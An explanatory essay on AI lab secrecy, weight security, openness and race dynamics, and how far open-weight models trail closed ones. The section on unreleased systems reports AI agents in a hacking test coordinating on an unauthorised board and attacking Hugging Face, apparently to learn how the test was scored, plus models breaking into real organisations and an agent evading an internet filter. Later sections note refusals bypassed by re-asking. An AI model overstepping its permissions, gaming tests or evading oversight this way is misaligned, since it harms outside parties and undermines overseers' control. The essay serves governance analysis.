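| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading intelligence agency on an ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
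| 5 | The most capable agencies on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Even Level 3 would require a company to limit how many employees can copy the weights and to watch for misuse by those who can. Level 5 is much harder to reach because the attacker may use flaws nobody else has discovered or tamper with hardware before it arrives. Nevo and colleagues thought reaching Level 5 would take years and government help.

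Developers say more about the attackers they plan for than about their level on this scale. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a stricter standard meant to stop criminal gangs and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. That standard is close to level 3, except that level 3 is supposed to deal with insiders.

RAND applied a similar five-level scale to ideas in July 2026. It said the measures at the lower levels closely match good industry practice and that most leading developers "might" already have them, but this is a guess that is not based on an inspection. Companies can reasonably withhold full details of their defences, since those could help a thief, but outsiders must then rely on what the companies say. Nothing in these statements suggests that a developer could keep its weights from a determined major power.

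### How much laboratories have stopped publishing

OpenAI's sparse 2023 report on GPT-4 set a pattern that other companies followed. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. In 2017 Google researchers had published the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it.

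The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers helped create, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. These averages are only roughly comparable because the companies and questions changed between editions. Companies were especially secretive about training data and computing power.

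Developers that withhold some of their work still publish long reports on the risks of models they release, along with research on how models work internally. They mostly hold back what a competitor could use to build a better model. A company may withhold material for commercial reasons and describe the choice as caution, and the two motives often lead to the same decision.

### What secrecy costs

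Companies that keep their methods private can repeat one another's mistakes. Suppose a developer discovers that a popular training technique teaches models to hide errors from their testers. If it tells nobody, its rivals may go on using the technique for years. Explaining the finding could reveal how the developer trains its models, so a strict policy would keep it private even though it concerns safety.

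Secrecy can also improve work within an organization. Cocks found GCHQ more collaborative than a university, because its staff brought half-finished ideas to one another and didn't mind who solved the problem. That fits what MIRI's researchers said about their closed retreats. But Cocks could not keep up with academic research, and learned about RSA from *Scientific American*. When he became chief mathematician, he helped set up an institute in Bristol where academics spend half their time on GCHQ's problems. An AI company can hire outsiders in the same way, although people who sign its confidentiality agreements are no longer free to warn everyone else.

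Keeping a system unpublished also harms the public. Legislators can't prepare for an ability they don't know exists, and people with less money or influence are usually the last to hear about it. Meanwhile, the system's owners may use it to trade shares, find flaws in other companies' software or build the next system.

### Security by obscurity

Computer security researchers have argued for decades about whether hiding a system protects it. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military codes, said that a good system should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if an enemy stole it. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put this more bluntly as "The enemy knows the system being used."

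The principle works because a key is small and easy to replace. If a spy learns how an army's code works, the army may need a new design and new machines, but it can replace a stolen key that afternoon. This is why customers' messages stayed secret after the RC4 cipher became public in 1994.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) accept in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* that hiding how a well-built system works may make it slightly safer, since attackers must first find that out. But they consider it a mistake to rely on secrecy, because an owner who discourages outsiders from looking for flaws may be the last to learn of them. They also cite Schneier's warning that openness helps only if people actually study the code and developers promptly fix the flaws found.

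The principle fits an AI system's safeguards well. If a filter works only because attackers don't know which words trigger it, it will fail as soon as someone finds those words by trial and error. A developer can describe such a filter to outside testers, let them attack it and repair the weaknesses they find.

It fits the model itself much less well. Weights have to stay secret like a key, but a developer can't replace them quickly, and training a new model doesn't disable the stolen one.

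Kerckhoffs's principle applies least well to ideas. Kerckhoffs was writing about systems that protect something, where openness helps the owner find faults. A faster way of training networks doesn't protect anything, and it has no key to keep secret, so publishing it makes the ability available to everyone. A developer can therefore accept Kerckhoffs's principle in full and still have a reason to keep some research private.

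Security researchers handle dangerous information with a compromise called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker first, allows time for a repair and then publishes. An AI developer could similarly tell other laboratories and the government about a risky finding before telling the public. This works best when there is something to repair. If the finding is only that a method makes models more powerful, waiting gives others time to prepare but doesn't make the method harmless.

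### When an unreleased system acts

An AI agent, a model that can run programs and use the internet, can affect outsiders while its developer is still testing it. This danger differs from those discussed so far, which come from outsiders who get hold of a model or an idea.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents. METR, a non-profit that studies AI risk, later described what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. METR thought the main aim was to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

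The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that agents from its own test were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune.

According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them internal, had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past an internet filter and asked an outside chatbot questions.

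All of these systems reached other people's computers without a public release. Withholding a model stops outsiders from using it, but preventing this kind of accident requires isolation, limited permissions and close monitoring. Secrecy may even make such an accident worse, because organisations that have not heard of an ability have no reason to defend against it.

### Oversight without publication

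Outsiders can check an unreleased system without the company publishing it. For example, independent evaluators can work inside the laboratory, where they test models in development and read internal records under a confidentiality agreement. Amodei proposed this for the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) and committed Anthropic to it. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI had promised to do the same.

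As of early October these were promises, and their value will depend on the terms. An evaluator whom the company can dismiss, or who needs its permission to publish, may be unable to tell anyone about a problem they find. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack shows that outsiders can say a good deal about a developer's internal agents without exposing its weights or training methods. But METR investigated after the damage was done, and an embedded evaluator is supposed to notice the unauthorised message board while the test is still running.

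On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. NDTV Profit reports that the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

Governments can also require developers to report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months. The public doesn't see the summaries, so a company can tell officials about an unreleased model without telling competitors. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

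Developers must tell California about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but much of the definition depends on death or injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might not count. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Officials in both states will depend mainly on what the developer notices and chooses to write down. In July, OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to realize that its own agents had probably carried it out.

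## How release choices spread capabilities and tighten the race

Anything a developer publishes reaches its competitors as well as its customers. If it helps competitors catch up, the developer has less time to test its next system before one of them builds something similar. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom gave this problem more weight than the effect of openness on the speed of progress. At the time, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences.

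### The dimensions of openness

Bostrom calls openness "a vector with multiple dimensions". A developer can be open to different degrees about its source code, scientific findings, data, safety techniques, capabilities, goals and management. Even the most open companies of 2017 could have gone further, for example by installing microphones so outsiders could follow research discussions and management meetings.

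He judges openness mainly by its effect on two problems that extremely advanced AI would create. The control problem is how to design a system that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get whoever commands such a system to use it for the common good.

In the short term, Bostrom favours almost any increase in openness, because people can easily copy code and ideas and put them to use. In the medium term, if a law or custom forced every company to share its discoveries, companies would earn less from them and might invest less in research. But they could still sell services around free software, and they would waste less effort repeating one another's work. Bostrom could not say whether such a rule would speed up or slow progress. A single laboratory that chose to share more would probably speed it up a little.

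Whether faster progress is good depends partly on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the people alive today die each year, so someone who cares mainly about the present generation has reason to want powerful AI soon, in case it can lengthen lives. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations has more reason to avoid a permanent catastrophe, even if that means a delay. Bostrom expects openness to change the speed of progress only modestly, so he focuses on how it affects competition.

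### How a leader loses the chance to pause

Suppose two laboratories have the same number of chips, but one has invented a method that trains an equally good model in half the time. If it publishes the method, it loses that advantage. When all developers have the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the frontier and the leader is less far ahead.

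A short lead is dangerous if some of the safety work can't begin until the system is nearly complete. Bostrom imagines a control method that takes six months to design, build and test after everything else works. A developer far enough ahead can stop for six months and still be first, but one with rivals close behind may lose the lead to a less careful developer. Having more rivals also makes it harder to get them all to agree to wait, and more likely that one will go ahead without safeguards.

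Bostrom makes the same argument about safety measures that reduce performance. If a safe system ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a leader with a big advantage could use it without falling behind while looking for a better method.

The argument shows that a long lead lets a developer pause, but not that the developer would. A company could spend the extra months on safety tests, or on selling a product that nobody else has. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on who is in the lead.

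The effect on the race also depends on when the developer publishes. An idea released many years before advanced AI arrives would probably have spread by then anyway, so publishing it early does little to reduce the eventual leader's advantage. A project could start open and close later, but Bostrom points out that if everyone knows it can close, its early openness doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits at the end.

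### What openness might prevent

Elon Musk defended the founding of OpenAI by saying that if everyone had powerful AI, no small group could use it to dominate the rest. Bostrom agrees that closer competition makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits. But freely available algorithms would not give everyone equal power. If computing power is scarce, the governments and companies that can afford the most chips have the advantage. If it is plentiful and only one idea is missing, a small group that finds the idea could combine it with everyone else's published work and take the lead.

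Bostrom is sceptical that several competing AI systems would keep one another in check, partly because openness encourages developers to build on the same code, so their systems could share the same flaw. He also worries about technologies that make attack much easier than defence. If many independent groups could each engineer a destructive microbe, preventing its release would require all of them to show restraint.

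Openness can attract outside help with both safety and capabilities, but Bostrom gives two reasons why safety could gain more. Developers can test performance more directly than safety, so they fool themselves about safety more easily, and an outsider's scepticism is more useful there. Safety also benefits everyone, so outsiders have relatively more reason to work on it than the developer's own staff do. The independent safety research on DeepSeek's R1 shows that outsiders will do such work when they can, though it doesn't show that they do more for safety than for performance. However, if the original developer were unusually careful, newcomers might care less about safety than its own staff do.

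The public can prepare better if it knows what AI systems can do and what their developers plan. Developers can tell the public this without publishing any code. This information could help a government decide when to regulate a project or take it over, but it could also encourage rivals, as the Navier–Stokes rumour encouraged OpenAI.

| What the developer shares | Main benefit | Main danger | Bostrom's judgement |
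|---|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Wider use, and less risk of a monopoly | Leaders lose the time to pause | Good in the short term; may be harmful near the arrival of advanced AI |
| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Other developers can use and improve them | They may reveal other technical details | Clearly good if little else leaks with them |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | Rivals may speed up | Mixed |
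| Goals and governance | Outsiders can supervise the project, and rivals have more reason to trust it | Little | Generally good |

Bostrom tentatively thinks the combined effects of a closer race would increase the risk of an irreversible catastrophe. He is more confident about sharing safety techniques and goals, which has less effect on a developer's lead. Rivals have less reason to cut corners if they expect to benefit from the winner's success, so he also recommends measures such as having them hold shares in one another's companies.

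### Krakovna's finer division

In *Clopen AI* (August 2016), Krakovna replied to an early version of Bostrom's paper. She agreed that developers should be open about strategic information, such as goals and timelines, but distinguished between kinds of technical information. She thought papers and data were safer to share than code, because turning a paper into a working system takes considerable skill, whereas anybody with enough computing power could run a human-level AI if all its code were published.

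She suggested publishing the objective function, the part of a program that scores how well the system performs, while withholding the optimisation code that finds ways to raise the score. The public could then check what the developer had set the system to achieve without receiving the means to build it.

This works less well for language models than for the systems Krakovna had in mind. The objective in the first stage of training is to predict the next token. That is public knowledge, and it is almost no help in predicting how the finished model will treat people. The rewards used in later stages are more informative, but they can also be a valuable part of the training method, and a model may learn something other than what its developers meant to reward.

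Withholding code has also proved only a modest obstacle for large companies, as Cottier found when he studied Meta's copy of GPT-3. Krakovna's broader suggestion that the leading companies agree on guidelines for what to share has held up better. She recognised, however, that outsiders would struggle to check whether the companies were following them.

### When publication helps defenders

Some published research helps people prevent attacks as well as carry them out. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) propose a way to judge whether attackers or defenders gain more. They ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. They also ask whether defenders already knew about the problem, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it.

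The attackers who gain most from a published discovery are skilled enough to apply it but couldn't have made it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this a "Goldilocks zone". A leading intelligence agency may not need the paper, and an amateur may not understand it.

Publishing software flaws is usually justified, because a company can often repair a flaw within weeks and send the repair to millions of computers automatically. Mechanical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. The case for publication is weaker still for nuclear weapons, since knowing how to build a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against a nuclear attack.

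Shevlane and Dafoe think many misuses of AI resemble the locks more than the software. Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. The scam worked because people trust familiar voices, and this habit is too useful to give up and can't be changed by a software update. Automatic detection may help, but it would mean monitoring calls, and attackers can adapt. When the makers of Grover, a model that writes fake news, discarded the articles their own detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

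They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They leave out the general benefits of science, which could still outweigh the added misuse. They also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. If every researcher reasons that way, everything gets published, much as releases that each add little risk can together add a lot. Researchers should instead ask what they would want the whole field to do.

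AI is now making the software case less reassuring. Developers of an open-source program normally publish a fix in its code before all users have the update, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, can respond by shipping fixes sooner, but it no longer looks safe to assume that defenders have weeks to spare.

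### How far open-weight models trail

If open-weight models quickly match hosted ones, a host's safeguards protect the public for only a short time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures how long open-weight models take to catch up, using an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), run their own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking, while CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers several subjects. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an earlier CAISI result. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses an index published by the company Artificial Analysis.

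| Estimate by | What it compares with earlier closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best open-weight models on a general index, January 2023 to October 2025 | About three months |
| Epoch AI | The best open-weight models on the same index, January to May 2026 | Four months, or six under a stricter rule |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 on a different general index | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 across several subjects | Six months |
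| CAISI | GLM-5.2 on hacking | Four months |
| Digital Watch, reporting CAISI's result | DeepSeek V4 Pro across several subjects | About eight months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks | Four months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on attacks against simulated networks | Just under seven months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 on a hacking index, October 2026 | Six to seven months |

Part of the disagreement comes from the rule for deciding when one model has matched another. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the highest-scoring open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the frontier model wasn't clearly better. To account for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted the open-weight model as a match if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Under this lenient rule, the average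 lag was four months. It rose to six when Epoch required the open-weight model's main score to be higher than the closed model's.

Epoch also found that the best open-weight model was eight points behind on average, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so the four-month figure may understate the gap.

AISI and CAISI measure the lag from the release of a closed model to the release of the open-weight model that matches it. Epoch averages the lag over every day, including days when the best open-weight model is already several months old. If an open-weight model comes out four months after the closed model it matches, and nobody releases a better open-weight model for two months, the daily lag in Epoch's average grows to six months, while the lag by AISI and CAISI's method stays at four.

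The measured lag also depends on what the test covers. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, hacked about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, but its overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. It also did much worse than Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language. Developers can train models to do well on public tests, and Epoch says open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. If so, lags based on public benchmarks are too short.

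Long tasks can expose weaknesses that short ones miss. One of AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it treats this result as weaker evidence. It couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

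How Moonshot's Kimi K3 compares with leading models seems to depend on the task. When it appeared in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at designing web pages in tests by the evaluator Arena, although American officials and companies had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the latest frontier models.

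Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones don't establish a single trend. Casper and colleagues cite earlier estimates of six to 12 months. AISI found that the lag in hacking ability fell from between six and ten months in 2025 to between four and seven in 2026. But Epoch's estimate of the general lag rose from three months to four, and its October figure for hacking is at the top of AISI's range. AISI also warned that its July figures did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

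### Six months of safety work and a four-month lead

Bostrom assumed six months of safety work but did not say how long the leader's lead might be, so the following calculations are an illustration and not his own.

Suppose the leader finishes its system on 1 January, except for the safety controls, which will be ready on 1 July. A rival four months behind finishes a similar system on 1 May. If the rival does its own six months of safety work, it will be ready on 1 November, after the leader. If it skips that work, it can use an unsafe system for two months before the leader's safe one is ready.

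If the leader had published its methods and cut its four-month lead to one month, its shortfall on the six months of safety work would have grown from two months to five. If it could do two months of that work before finishing the system, only four would remain, which its original lead would just cover. Sharing the control method could also help, since a rival that had rejected six months of safety work might accept spending two weeks installing someone else's method. This is a practical reason for Bostrom's different verdicts on capabilities research and safety techniques.

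Safety controls that reduce performance shorten a lead in the same way. If the leader's system with controls is only as capable as its system without them would have been three months earlier, a four-month lead shrinks to one month.

The leading company's closest rival is usually another company with a closed model, so Epoch's four-month gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one usually overstates the leader's lead. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Epoch scores them at 155.9 and 155.3, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed two weeks later at 156.6. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, released in late January, scored 148.2.

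A company with a two-week lead that spent six months on safety work would be exposed to competitors for five and a half of those months, even if nobody published another set of weights. But these release dates don't cover unpublished models, such as OpenAI's mathematics model, so a company may be further ahead or further behind than its products suggest.

The three companies also complicate Bostrom's argument, because their models remain close even though they keep their weights private and have become more secretive about their methods. Employees who change jobs carry ideas with them, and all three companies build on the same older research and can afford enormous numbers of chips. Nobody has worked out how much each factor contributes. Secrecy may have made the lead longer than it would have been under full openness, but the lead is still too short for Bostrom's six months.

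The open-weight lag would matter more if the leading closed developers agreed to pause together. Open-weight developers would then be the closest rivals outside the agreement, and they might catch up within four to seven months. Their progress could also slow, however, because some allegedly train their models on closed models' answers.

### Users and builders

When Moonshot publishes a model's weights, thousands of people can start using it the same day, but the number of companies able to train such a model from scratch hardly changes. The open-weight lag therefore measures how long users wait for a copy. Bostrom's argument about the race depends instead on how quickly developers can build their own models.

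Running a model requires its weights and a suitable computer. The hardware may be expensive at first, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. Building a model requires a method, training data and much more computing power. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as many.

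Shevlane and Dafoe noticed that each part of a release helps a different group. A new scientific idea matters most to capable teams that hadn't thought of it. Code helps less skilled people, because experts can often write their own from the paper. Weights help people who can't afford to train the model. By this reasoning, OpenAI's brief description of o1 mostly helped builders, and the open weights of gpt-oss mostly helped users. DeepSeek helped both groups when it published R1 with a paper explaining its method. A hosted model can also help both, since builders can distil its answers.

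Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 blog post, describes how this distinction changed its author's mind about openness. The author and others had objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because they expected advanced AI to be an algorithm that could leak and let anyone who obtained it become a frontier laboratory. The importance of computing power made that much less likely. The author says that people with open weights can now use a model but can't improve on it.

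A small company could fine-tune an open-weight model to make the best available model for reading medical scans. It would still need far more chips to overtake the leading developers in every area.

### Misuse doesn't require a lead

Astral Codex Ten argues that open-weight models add little to the risk of AI seizing power from people, as long as closed models stay ahead. The post puts the lead at about six months and expects it to last. If developers learned to make closed models safe, those models could warn people about dangerous open-weight models six months in advance and help prepare defences. The argument depends on closed models being safe, which the post acknowledges nobody yet knows how to ensure.

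A criminal needs only a model that is good enough for the crime. If a hospital hasn't fixed the security flaws in its computers, an attacker can break in with last year's model. The open-weight model that attacked Firefox was six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, by Epoch's measure. Open-weight models can also be cheaper. AISI estimated that a long run of its simulated attacks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, against $85 with either of the Claude models it compared.

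Safeguards did little to hinder the testers. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, but it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack on a software flaw. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got around this by asking again.

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to find and fix flaws with the best closed models before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. This helps only if defenders use the time, and a small hospital without access to the strongest hacking models depends on its software suppliers to do so.

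Open weights also help defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted there, calls this overstated because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week as ransomware gangs can. The Hugging Face case supports Delangue's claim that open models are useful to skilled defenders, but the company is an AI firm with specialists who knew how to use one.

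Astral Codex Ten accepts that misuse is the more troubling risk but opposes spending political effort on an immediate ban. It predicts that governments will act after the first serious incidents, before hacking or AI-assisted terrorism becomes catastrophic. An AI that makes a biological attack twice as deadly should come before one that makes it a thousand times deadlier, so there ought to be a warning. The post also raises the best objection to this view: biological attacks are rare and AI is improving quickly, so AI may move from the mild danger to the extreme one before anyone attempts an attack.

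Waiting for a warning is also riskier with open weights than with hosted models, because a ban passed after an attack would stop new releases but leave existing copies in use.
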